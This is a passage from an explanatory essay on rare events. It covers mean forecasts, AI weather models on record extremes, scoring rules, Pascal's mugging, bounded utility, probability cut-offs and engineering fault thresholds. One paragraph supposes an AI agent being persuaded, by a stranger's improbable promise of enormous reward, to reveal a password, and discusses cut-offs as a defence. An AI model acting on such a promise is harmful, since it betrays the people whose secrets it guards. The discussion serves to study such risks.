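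A good model should give lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, and *FreqBLiMP* (2026) found that every base model it tested did. Low probabilities are therefore not a fault in themselves, and it is more useful to test whether a model can handle a rare word correctly. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), accuracy fell sharply from common words to rare ones, but it stayed above the 50% expected from guessing even for words that had appeared once in training. On one task, the gap between the best and worst models was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most common, and an average over ordinary text would hide most of that gap.

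*GRAFT* (2026) found a clearer failure in continuous diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually removing noise. These models used common words almost exactly as often as people do, but too few rare ones. Increasing the model's size from 105 million to 652 million parameters made no difference for the rarest words. A standard quality measure can miss this because it rates text by its probability under an older model, GPT-2, which gives rare words low probabilities.

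### Why squared error flattens extremes

Many models predict a single number instead of a probability for each outcome. If $Y$ is the outcome, $x$ the information available and $a$ the forecast, the expected squared error is

$$E[(Y-a)^2\mid x]=\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)+\big(E[Y\mid x]-a\big)^2.$$

The variance doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice of $a$ is $E[Y\mid x]$, the conditional mean. This is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the available information.

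Suppose that tomorrow's high has a 90% chance of being 30 °C and a 10% chance of being 42 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. A model that minimises squared error forecasts the conditional mean, 31.2 °C, even though the high will be either 30 °C or 42 °C. The model could have all the information it needs to put the chance of a record at 10% and still output 31.2 °C. Its forecast would exceed the record only if the chance of 42 °C were more than five in six.

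With absolute error, the best forecast is the median, which is 30. Squared error penalises large errors more heavily, which raises the best forecast to 31.2. But with either loss, a single number can't show that there is a small chance of a very different outcome.

Over many days, ideal mean forecasts vary less than the weather, because the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the average variance of the outcomes around each forecast. The forecasts therefore vary less the further ahead they are made, because more uncertainty remains about next week than about tomorrow.

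Squared error is also a special case of maximum likelihood. For a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and fixed width $\sigma$, the negative log-likelihood of an outcome $y$ is $(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Training on squared error therefore amounts to fitting only the curve's centre. The curve's width and shape stay fixed, so it cannot represent a second peak at 42 °C.

### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

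*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models had learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

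The records are the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, taken separately for each calendar month at each land point on a 0.25-degree grid, excluding Antarctica. The weather in 2020 broke the heat records in 162,751 cases, the cold records in 32,991 and the wind records in 53,345, where a case is one grid point at one time.

Across all weather, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolating beyond the range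 of their training data.

Predicting the conditional mean is another reason models underestimate extremes. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that even an ideal mean forecast is too low, on average, for outcomes selected because they were high. Raising the selection threshold never reduces this average shortfall. Suppose the temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the forecast is always 38 °C. This is the best possible mean forecast, and nothing caps it. It is still about 3 degrees too low on average for days above 40 °C, and nearly 5 degrees too low for days above 42 °C.

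### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the extremes that happened also rewards exaggeration. In the earlier example, someone who forecasts 42 °C every day has no error on record-breaking days, while someone who forecasts the correct mean is off by 10.8 degrees. The false alarms on the other 90% of days aren't scored, so forecasting a record every day gets the best score. In general, the forecast with the lowest squared error on days above a threshold $t$ is $E[Y\mid Y>t]$ instead of $E[Y]$. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

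Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the dilemma and report checks designed to avoid it. In one, they selected cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not a record occurred. HRES was still more accurate. They also varied how high a forecast had to be to count as a warning. HRES raised fewer false alarms for the same share of records correctly forecast.

These checks answer the objection about selection, but the results also depend on which estimate of the weather researchers treat as true. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, keeping the forecasts and the selected heat records the same. Against ERA5, the typical two-day error was 1.4 degrees for GraphCast and 2.3 for HRES. Against ECMWF's operational analysis, which estimates the weather at the moment a forecast starts, GraphCast's error was still 1.4 degrees,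 but HRES's fell to 0.9. For observed wind records, HRES had the smaller error against both references.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the score directly in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhongwei Zhang was also the first author of the earlier study. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, using forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022 with lead times of one to ten days. All four models started from the same ECMWF analyses, which also served as the truth. The results below combine all lead times.

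| Model | Heat records missed | Heat warnings that were false | Heat records forecast per 100 observed | Wind records missed | Wind records forecast per 100 observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 | 62% | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 | 91% | 27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 | 90% | 15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 | 96% | 18 |

HRES forecast almost exactly the right number of wind records but missed 62% of those that occurred. It simulates one possible future, so it can produce about as many storms as the real atmosphere while putting many of them in the wrong place or at the wrong time. The AI models' flattened forecasts contain fewer storms.

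When models were scored only on observed records, HRES was generally the best for heat, cold and wind. Another score used all cases but counted only errors involving values beyond the record, and on that score HRES did worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. The second score is also biased, because it penalises a forecast above the record with an outcome below it three times as heavily as the opposite mistake, when both values are equally far from the record. It would therefore suit a user for whom false alarms are expensive, but would be a poor choice for someone issuing warnings of deadly heat.

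### Scoring a whole distribution

Forecasters can avoid having to choose a single number by giving a probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well such a forecast did. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than $z$, and the outcome is $y$, the score is

$$\operatorname{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

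The term $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome was no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. At each temperature $z$, the formula squares the difference between the forecast probability and this term, and the integral adds up the results. The score is in degrees, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

Weather centres usually produce a distribution by running an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. For an ensemble, an equivalent formula is

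$$\operatorname{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The score is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws.

In the example with a 10% chance of 42 °C, the correct distribution has a CRPS of $0.1^2\times12=0.12$ on an ordinary day and $0.9^2\times12=9.72$ on a record-breaking one, which averages to 1.08. The table compares this distribution with three single-number forecasts, using its mean to calculate the squared errors.

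| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, record days only | CRPS, all days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 30 °C | 14.4 | 144.0 | 1.20 |
| Always 31.2 °C | 13.0 | 116.6 | 2.16 |
| Always 42 °C | 129.6 | 0.0 | 10.80 |
| 90% for 30 °C, 10% for 42 °C | 13.0 | 116.6 | 1.08 |

Only the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) distinguishes a forecast of the correct distribution from a forecast of just its mean, and it ranks the correct distribution first. Statisticians call a score proper if, as here, reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected result.

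But CRPS is even less sensitive than likelihood to very rare events. Leaving out the hot outcome and always forecasting 30 °C raises the average CRPS only from 1.08 to 1.20. If the hot outcome has probability $p$, the increase is $12p^2$ degrees, which is 0.000012 for a one-in-a-thousand event. The same omission would make the average negative log-likelihood infinite. Training on CRPS therefore rewards a model very little for learning the probability of an event that rare.

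To focus on records without creating the forecaster's dilemma, researchers restrict the integral to values beyond the record and still average over all days. With a record of 40 °C, the correct distribution then has an average score of 0.18, while a constant forecast of 42 °C has an average score of 1.8, which is ten times worse.

### AI ensembles and the physics-based ensemble

Van Velthoven and colleagues used this restricted score to compare four AI systems (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Each AI system produced 32 to 64 forecasts per case. The test covered land areas in 2022 on a 1.5-degree grid, with ERA5 as the main reference and lead times of two to ten days. None of the AI systems had trained on 2022 data.

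For records since 1979, the AI systems' scores two days ahead were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantages shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the systems scored 16–19% better, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse.

The two-day advantage for heat grew to 55–62% when the threshold was raised to two standard deviations above the old record, with the standard deviation calculated from year-to-year variation in the monthly extreme. However, only 28 observed cases were that extreme, and some may belong to the same heatwave. For wind at that threshold, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble at ten days.

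Much of the advantage for heat came from days when no record fell. At two days, these days accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the old record. When a record did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. The physics-based ensemble forecast the most extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. Fewer false alarms are useful, but a health service mainly worried about missing a heatwave would gain less than the headline figures suggest. WeatherNext 2 did better when cold records fell. For the most extreme of these, its average error on the restricted score was 0.38 degrees, about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

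*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for AI models on observed heat records as well. The study tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of the AI model GenCast, on a finer grid and used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced its figure to 9–16%, so most of those misses came from biases that users could correct.

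These results also depend on which dataset is used to check the forecasts. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking heat cases for 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the AI systems no longer consistently outperformed the physics-based one. The AI systems did better again when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are more independent. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in an AI ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI advantage is therefore probably real for heat, though smaller than the comparison with the operational analysis suggests.

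### The objective and the lack of data

Much of the AI models' weakness on temperature records seems to come from having them output a single number. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to do poorly on records too, because they learn from the same historical data. Yet the systems in the October studies, also trained mostly on ERA5, did well on heat and cold. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models itself.

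There is also evidence that the single-number forecasts contained more information about extremes than their values suggested. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities based on what had usually happened when the model gave a similar value. For instance, a forecast of 36 °C might correspond to a substantial chance of 40 °C. After this correction, GraphCast outperformed HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time in the 2020 data. The paper fitted the correction to the same data it used for scoring, so the result measures potential skill. In the 2022 comparison with a common operational reference, HRES remained the best at short lead times even after such a correction.

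This flattening is a separate problem from the small weight of rare events in an average. A mean forecast would be flattened even if the model had unlimited data and had learned every probability perfectly. Giving record-breaking events more weight in training would raise the forecasts but would also cause more false alarms. Predicting a distribution removes the flattening without adding false alarms. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 learned to predict distributions by minimising CRPS, in which records have very little weight. Presumably they could still forecast records because the patterns that produce ordinary heat also produce record heat.

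The weather studies are much weaker evidence about missing data. A local record may not be new to a model trained on global data, since 40 °C is unprecedented in some cities and normal in others. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point, and add that weather can be unfamiliar without breaking a record. Missing data is a more plausible explanation for the wind results, but the coarse grid and the flattening of local peaks could also explain them. A more direct test, which Wessel and colleagues recommend, is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them.

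## Expected utility and outcomes of tiny probability

Even with a perfect forecast of a rare disaster, we must still decide how much to spend on preventing it. As the guard example showed, weighing harm by its probability can justify a costly precaution against a very rare event if we estimate both correctly. Philosophers mostly worry that expected utility gives rare events too much weight, because an outcome with almost no chance of happening can decide a choice if it is good or bad enough.

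### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion, or $10^{-16}$. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is $10^{-16}\times10^{18}=100$ days and the loss is one day, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

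Pascal could refuse if larger promises were less believable, as he reasons earlier in the dialogue when he doubts that the mugger even has 20,000 livres. But the probability of payment would have to fall at least as fast as the promise grows. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that it does not fall this fast for anyone who gives some positive probability to the mugger being able and willing to deliver any finite amount. The mugger can then keep raising the promise until the offer has a positive expected value.

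Russell (2022) continues the dialogue in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities. This is sensible when the answer depends on telling $10^{-16}$ from $10^{-19}$. Another reply is that some other stranger might reward people who keep their wallets, so the remote possibilities cancel out. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) discusses the same reply for infinite rewards and finds it suspiciously convenient to assume that the possibilities cancel exactly in every case.

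### The devil's offers

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) reaches a conclusion similar to the mugging's, but by steps that each seem reasonable. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After ten swaps, the person has a 99% chance of ten billion years. After 50,000, the person has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of getting $10^{50{,}000}$ years, and almost certainly dies that night.

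Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless (many philosophers say fanatical) if, for any certain good, it ranks an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good higher. They call a theory timid if it sometimes ranks a gamble as worse after a slight drop in probability, no matter how much the payoff grows. They prove that any theory that is neither reckless nor timid violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

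Expected-utility maximisation is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one, so how much tiny probabilities affect its decisions depends on the utility function chosen.

### Bounded utility

The first of the two main repairs is to set a limit on utility. Suppose that $x$ extra years of happy life have the utility

$$U(x)=\frac{x}{x+100}.$$

A hundred years are then worth 0.5, 100,000 years are worth 0.999, and no number of years is worth more than 1. Someone with this utility function accepts the devil's first five offers and stops with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, because the sixth swap would raise the utility of success by 0.0009 but lower its probability by about 0.001. Pascal would also refuse the mugger, because at a probability of $10^{-16}$ no promise can be worth more than $10^{-16}$, while the happy day he would give up is worth about 0.00003. The limit has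 to be low enough, however, since Pascal would still pay if his utility stopped rising only at $10^{20}$ days.

There are also theoretical reasons for a limit. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if this takes $n$ tosses, the prize is $2^n$ units of utility. Each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The game is then worth more than any prize it can give, so a winner would always trade the prize for another game. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory allows gambles like this, unless it rejects the basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens. According to Kosonen, the standard axioms of expected utility require a limit.

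But an agent whose utility has an upper limit becomes extremely cautious near that limit. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options that depend on a fair coin. If it lands heads, the first gives $10^{10}$ years of happy life and the second gives $10^{80}$. If it lands tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. If $10^{10}$ years are already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years of happy life. A limit on the total value of the world also makes the importance of helping people on Earth depend on how well things have gone in distant galaxies.

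Beckstead and Thomas find it especially hard to accept a limit on how bad disasters can get. Suppose that $d$ deaths have a disutility of $d/(d+1\text{ million})$. A disaster that kills 100 million people then has a disutility of 0.990, and one that kills a billion has a disutility of 0.999. An agent with this utility function would prefer a gamble with a 98% chance of a billion deaths and a 2% chance of none to 100 million certain deaths, because the gamble's expected disutility is $0.98\times0.999$, or 0.979, which is less than 0.990. Developers who restrict an agent's rewards to a fixed range risk a similar problem, since any two disasters that receive the lowest reward count as equally bad.

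### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The other main repair leaves utilities unchanged and treats very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter. Smith revived the idea in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), and Monton defended a version of it in 2019.

Razdan (2026), in *Bounding the Long Tail*, applies the idea to AI agents. Suppose that revealing a password has a utility of −1,000 for an agent, and that the agent assigns a probability of $10^{-12}$ to a stranger keeping a promise to reward it. Revealing the password then has the higher expected utility if the promised reward has a utility above $10^{15}$, and the stranger never has to deliver it. An agent with a cut-off would ignore the promise. Razdan considers a limit on utility a useful extra safeguard but doesn't want to require one, because a designer may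 want an agent to value every additional unit of output equally.

The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected such cut-offs in 1951, partly because he considered them arbitrary. Razdan proposes that the cut-off should be at least the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception has failed, for instance because of corrupted software. Engineers could estimate that probability from component failure rates, and Razdan suggests that it might be $10^{-10}$ or less for a well-designed system. Razdan argues that if a hypothesis is less likely than such a failure, a failure will always better explain any evidence for it.

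That is true only if a failure would have produced the same evidence. Suppose a lottery draws one of $10^{12}$ numbers at random, and the agent reads the result on a screen. The agent was a hundred times more likely to malfunction than that number was to win. But a malfunction could have produced any of the $10^{12}$ numbers, so the agent should still believe the screen. A liar, by contrast, makes exactly the promise that the agent hears. Razdan's argument is therefore much stronger against muggers than against, say, an improbable leak that several independent sensors report.

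Razdan also considers the objection that a cut-off would make agents ignore grave dangers such as a nuclear meltdown, and replies that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than $10^{-10}$. But this depends on whether the probability is measured per year or per decision. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per year, which is well above the cut-off, has a chance of about $3\times10^{-14}$ per decision, which is far below it.

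### Dividing and combining outcomes

A similar problem arises within a single decision. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether "ten years of happy life" is one outcome with a probability of one half or a vast number of slightly different lives, each with a probability below the cut-off. On the second description, a simple cut-off rule would ignore all of them. If the payoff varies continuously between 0 and 1, each exact value has probability zero, so the rule ignores everything. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that an agent can group neighbouring outcomes before applying the cut-off. This works for smooth ranges of payoffs, but someone still has to choose how wide the groups are, and the probability of a wide enough group will exceed any cut-off.

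Small risks can also add up. Suppose a machine has 10,000 possible faults, each with a probability of one in ten million, and otherwise works normally. An agent with a cut-off of one in a million ignores every fault, although the chance that one of them occurs is about one in a thousand. Smith requires the cut-off to be no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome, which Razdan says avoids Arrow's version of this objection. This requirement ensures that the agent never ignores every outcome. But the machine's normal operation is likely enough to meet it easily, so the agent can still ignore all 10,000 faults.

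Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, called tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and sets one aside only if the combined chance of anything at least as bad, or of anything at least as good, is below the cut-off. It uses those outcomes only to break ties. How finely someone divides the outcomes no longer matters. With a cut-off of one in a million, the rule would ignore only the worst thousandth of the machine's fault risk, though that thousandth may contain the faults that matter most. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), by contrast, averages over the worst cases and ignores the rest.

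Tail discounting also makes a great deal depend on tiny differences in probability near the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance just below the cut-off of creating $10^{80}$ good lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one. The rule doesn't eliminate long shots either. If the cut-off is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff still beats any certain good. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that agents who exclude unlikely states are indifferent between taking a small risk and a much smaller one. They would have no reason to spend anything on making an ignored fault a hundred times rarer.

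Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either leads to verdicts much like the reckless ones or produces circular preferences, and that letting the cut-off vary with context doesn't help.

Kosonen considers a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Suppose that an agent ignores chances below one in a million. Option A is a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving a million lives, and option B saves one life for certain. The agent prefers A, which saves ten lives on average. Now suppose that either option will go ahead only if a gate opens, which has a one-in-20 chance of happening. A's overall chance of success falls to one in two million, so the agent ignores it and pays a small fee to swap A for B. If the gate then opens, A's chance of success is back to 1 in 100,000, and the agent pays again to swap back. It has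 paid two fees and holds the option it started with. If the gate stays shut, the agent has paid one fee and neither option goes ahead.

One reply is that an agent can make a plan at the start and stick to it, an approach known as resolute choice. Such an agent would refuse to swap back after the gate opened, even though it would then prefer A. Kosonen examines resolute choice but still regards money pumps of this type as a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

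Given such problems, Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that it is better to accept the reckless verdicts. The case for accepting them isn't decisive either. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* derives recklessness from two attractive principles. The first is that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. The second is that uncertainty about distant events we can't affect should not change our choices. However, the two principles contradict each other when extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. For an AI agent that strangers can bargain with, a cut-off that applies only to unverifiable promises seems easier to defend than one that covers every improbable event.

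### Bets that multiply wealth

A common argument for maximising expected utility is that it works well in the long run, because the average gain per choice usually approaches the expected gain. Kosonen observes that this argument fails if the good outcome is so rare that it will almost certainly never occur. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues more carefully that all but the most risk-averse agents facing a long series of choices would want every choice in the series to maximise expected value. Such arguments are most persuasive when gains add up from one choice to the next, because gains that multiply behave very differently.

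Suppose a gambler stakes everything on a fair coin in each round. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. Mean wealth grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. The table shows the results for a gambler who starts with £1,000.

| Rounds | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
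|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | £1,629 | £590 | 38% |
| 100 | about £131,500 | £5.15 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about £$10^{24}$ | far below a penny | about 0.01% |

After 100 rounds, more than nine-tenths of the gambler's mean wealth comes from histories with at least 65 heads, which have a combined probability of about 0.2%. The longer the gambler plays, the rarer the histories that account for most of the mean, and in almost every history the gambler's wealth eventually shrinks towards zero.

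The physicist Ole Peters argued in 2019 that the mean is the wrong guide here. It averages over many possible histories, whereas a gambler lives through only one. Peters recommends maximising the growth rate that a single history approaches over a long time, known as the time average. For bets that multiply wealth, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which changes in each round by

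$$\tfrac12\ln1.5+\tfrac12\ln0.6\approx-0.053.$$

The gambler should therefore refuse to stake everything. Staking a quarter of the total each time would instead make wealth grow by about 0.6% a round in the long run. Under Peters's rule, a gambler whose gains add instead of multiplying should maximise expected wealth. On this view, the right rule depends on how wealth changes over time, not on the gambler's taste for risk.

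Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in 2020 that expected utility already covers the case. Under that theory, people should maximise expected utility, not expected wealth, and someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth will refuse the bet for the same reason. They are right, so the multiplicative bet is not a counterexample to expected utility. Peters's argument is still a good reason to use logarithms if someone reinvests everything over many rounds. It is less relevant to a bet that occurs once. It is also less relevant to 10,000 gamblers who toss separate coins and share their winnings equally after every round, since each would gain close to 5% a round for a long time.

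Logarithmic utility also handles tiny probabilities badly. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent using this rule rejects any bet with a chance of total ruin, however remote. The logarithm has no upper limit, so a mugger could still persuade the agent to pay by promising a large enough fortune.

### Where an agent's probabilities and utilities come from

Pascal assigns a probability to the mugger's promise by reasoning, but an agent that learns from samples may never encounter the outcomes that dominate such a calculation. Suppose it decides whether to take the multiplicative bet from the final wealth in 1,000 simulated games of 1,000 rounds each. There is about an 87% chance that every game ends in a loss. The agent would then learn to refuse, even if its reward were wealth itself and betting increased the true mean. Muggings are a greater danger to agents that reason explicitly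 about offers, as in the password example above.

People usually set an agent's utilities by choosing its reward. In the guard example, an agent whose designers recorded a loss of a hundred million as one million would never guard, however well it maximised expected utility. Lee and colleagues base their account of black swans on errors like this. Their model contains three versions of an unchanging world: the real one, the one people perceive, and the agent's estimate of the perceived one. They define a black swan as a combination of a situation and an action that has a small but nonzero probability, which people treat as zero, and causes harm that people greatly underestimate.

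In this model, more experience brings the agent's estimate closer to the perceived world, but the perceived world stays wrong. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no amount of experience can reduce the error in how well a strategy seems to perform below a certain minimum. This minimum grows as people underestimate the harm more. They also show that misperception need not change the best action in a one-step problem, where distorted rewards keep their order, but that distorted probabilities alone can change it in a problem with three states and two steps.

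The direction of people's errors is harder to predict. Lee and colleagues take their distortions from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks. In their example, someone pays a premium of 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the average loss is only 10. Under the paper's assumptions about how people value losses, paying makes sense only if the buyer treats the 1% chance as more than 1.5%. The buyer exaggerates a rare loss, whereas people must dismiss a rare loss for it to be a black swan. Both errors are plausible, so designers can't correct for them simply by making every rare harm count for more.

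*Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) attributes black swans to abrupt changes in how large events can get, and disputes that they can arise in an unchanging world. The researchers drew 100 values from a simulated, unchanging power law with an upper limit, then drew 100,000 more, and repeated this 1,000 times. None of the new records was as far out of line with the earlier values as the four real black swans the study identified.

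The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Quantifying the Unexpected* compares each event with a power law fitted to earlier data, while Lee and colleagues compare it with what people believed. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* argues that black swans depend on the observer, since a turkey's slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. Even an unchanging power law may produce events that ruin a developer who had assumed a normal distribution but would not surprise a statistician who had fitted the right curve.

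## How fault thresholds leave rare cases out

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to ignore very small probabilities, but engineers do it routinely. They decide which events a design must survive, which sensor readings to reject and how suspicious a signal must be to raise an alarm. People who train AI models often delete or shrink extreme examples. Each of these decisions uses a fault threshold, a cut-off that determines which cases get attention. Most of what a threshold excludes is noise, error or a danger too remote to spend money on. But a rare disaster can look much like noise or error, so the threshold may exclude it too, even if the system's objective gives it plenty of weight.

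### Events too improbable to design for

The best-known design threshold comes from aviation. Safety analysts list an aircraft's possible failure conditions, such as losing all wheel braking, and estimate how bad and how probable each one is. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets stricter probability limits for conditions with worse effects.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
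|---|---|---:|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about $10^{-9}$ |

The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is about one occurrence per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this limit from a target of less than one accident per ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. The derivation assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total. With 1,000 such conditions, the same individual limit would allow ten times as many accidents.

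Chemical plants, machinery and railways use a similar scale of safety integrity levels. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a safety function that works continuously must have a rate of dangerous failures below $10^{-5}$ per hour at level 1 and below $10^{-8}$ at level 4, the strictest. For a function needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the chance of failure when it is needed must be below one in ten at level 1 and below one in 10,000 at level 4.

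Without some cut-off, designers would have to protect against an endless list of dangers, and each precaution would add cost, weight and new parts that could fail. A former ExxonMobil engineer describes how the oil and gas industry sets its cut-off in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Analysts look for the worst "credible scenario", a category that includes an exploding reactor but not a meteor strike on the plant. The highest risk the industry routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of one death.

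Aircraft designers must account for a combination of failures unless they can show that it is improbable enough to leave out. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988, replaced in 2024), they had to assume that further failures would follow the first one unless the combination was "extremely improbable". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses similar wording. This rule is cautious about the combinations people think of, but any they miss are left out without an estimate of their probability.

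The FAA has other safeguards against wrong estimates. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part seems. For some conditions, such as icing worse than the aircraft is certified for, the FAA has no accepted probability. The manufacturer must then justify its own figure or assume the condition will occur. A lack of data therefore makes the requirement stricter, whereas an event missing from a training sample has no influence on training.

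The FAA also requires designers to consider weather and other outside conditions only up to a severity based on certification standards and precedent. A storm worse than any precedent is therefore outside the requirement. Safety margins, which the FAA recommends partly for unforeseeable conditions, may still cover it.

### Why reliability targets overlook disasters

A threshold can also exclude rare events when engineers apply it to a system's total probability of failure. Matthiesen and colleagues point out that natural disasters add little to a mobile network's total, so conventional reliability-based design treats them as irrelevant.

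Suppose that ordinary faults cause 1,000 outages a year and a major flood causes one outage per century. Complete protection against floods would prevent an average of 0.01 outages a year. Reducing ordinary faults by 0.1% would prevent one a year, a hundred times as many. If the target counts outages, engineers would do better to ignore the flood and work on the ordinary faults.

The answer changes if the target measures lost service. Suppose each ordinary fault cuts off 100 people for an hour, while the flood cuts off a million people for a week. Ordinary faults then cause 100,000 person-hours of lost service a year, and the flood causes an average of 1.68 million, about 17 times as much. Aviation partly avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for catastrophic failures, so a manufacturer can't make up for them by reducing minor faults.

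### Filters for implausible readings

A filter discards measurements that change too fast, fall outside a plausible range or differ too much from other sensors' readings. This is usually right, because a sensor is far more likely to fail than a large aircraft is to change its angle by 50 degrees in a fraction of a second. A common method is to install three sensors and use the middle reading, or median. If the sensors read 2, 2 and 50 degrees, the median is 2, while the average is 18.

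The method fails when most of the sensors are wrong. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), describes this happening on a test flight of an Airbus A340 in December 1991. The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The two on the right side were temporarily wrong, and the flight computers rejected the correct one on the left.

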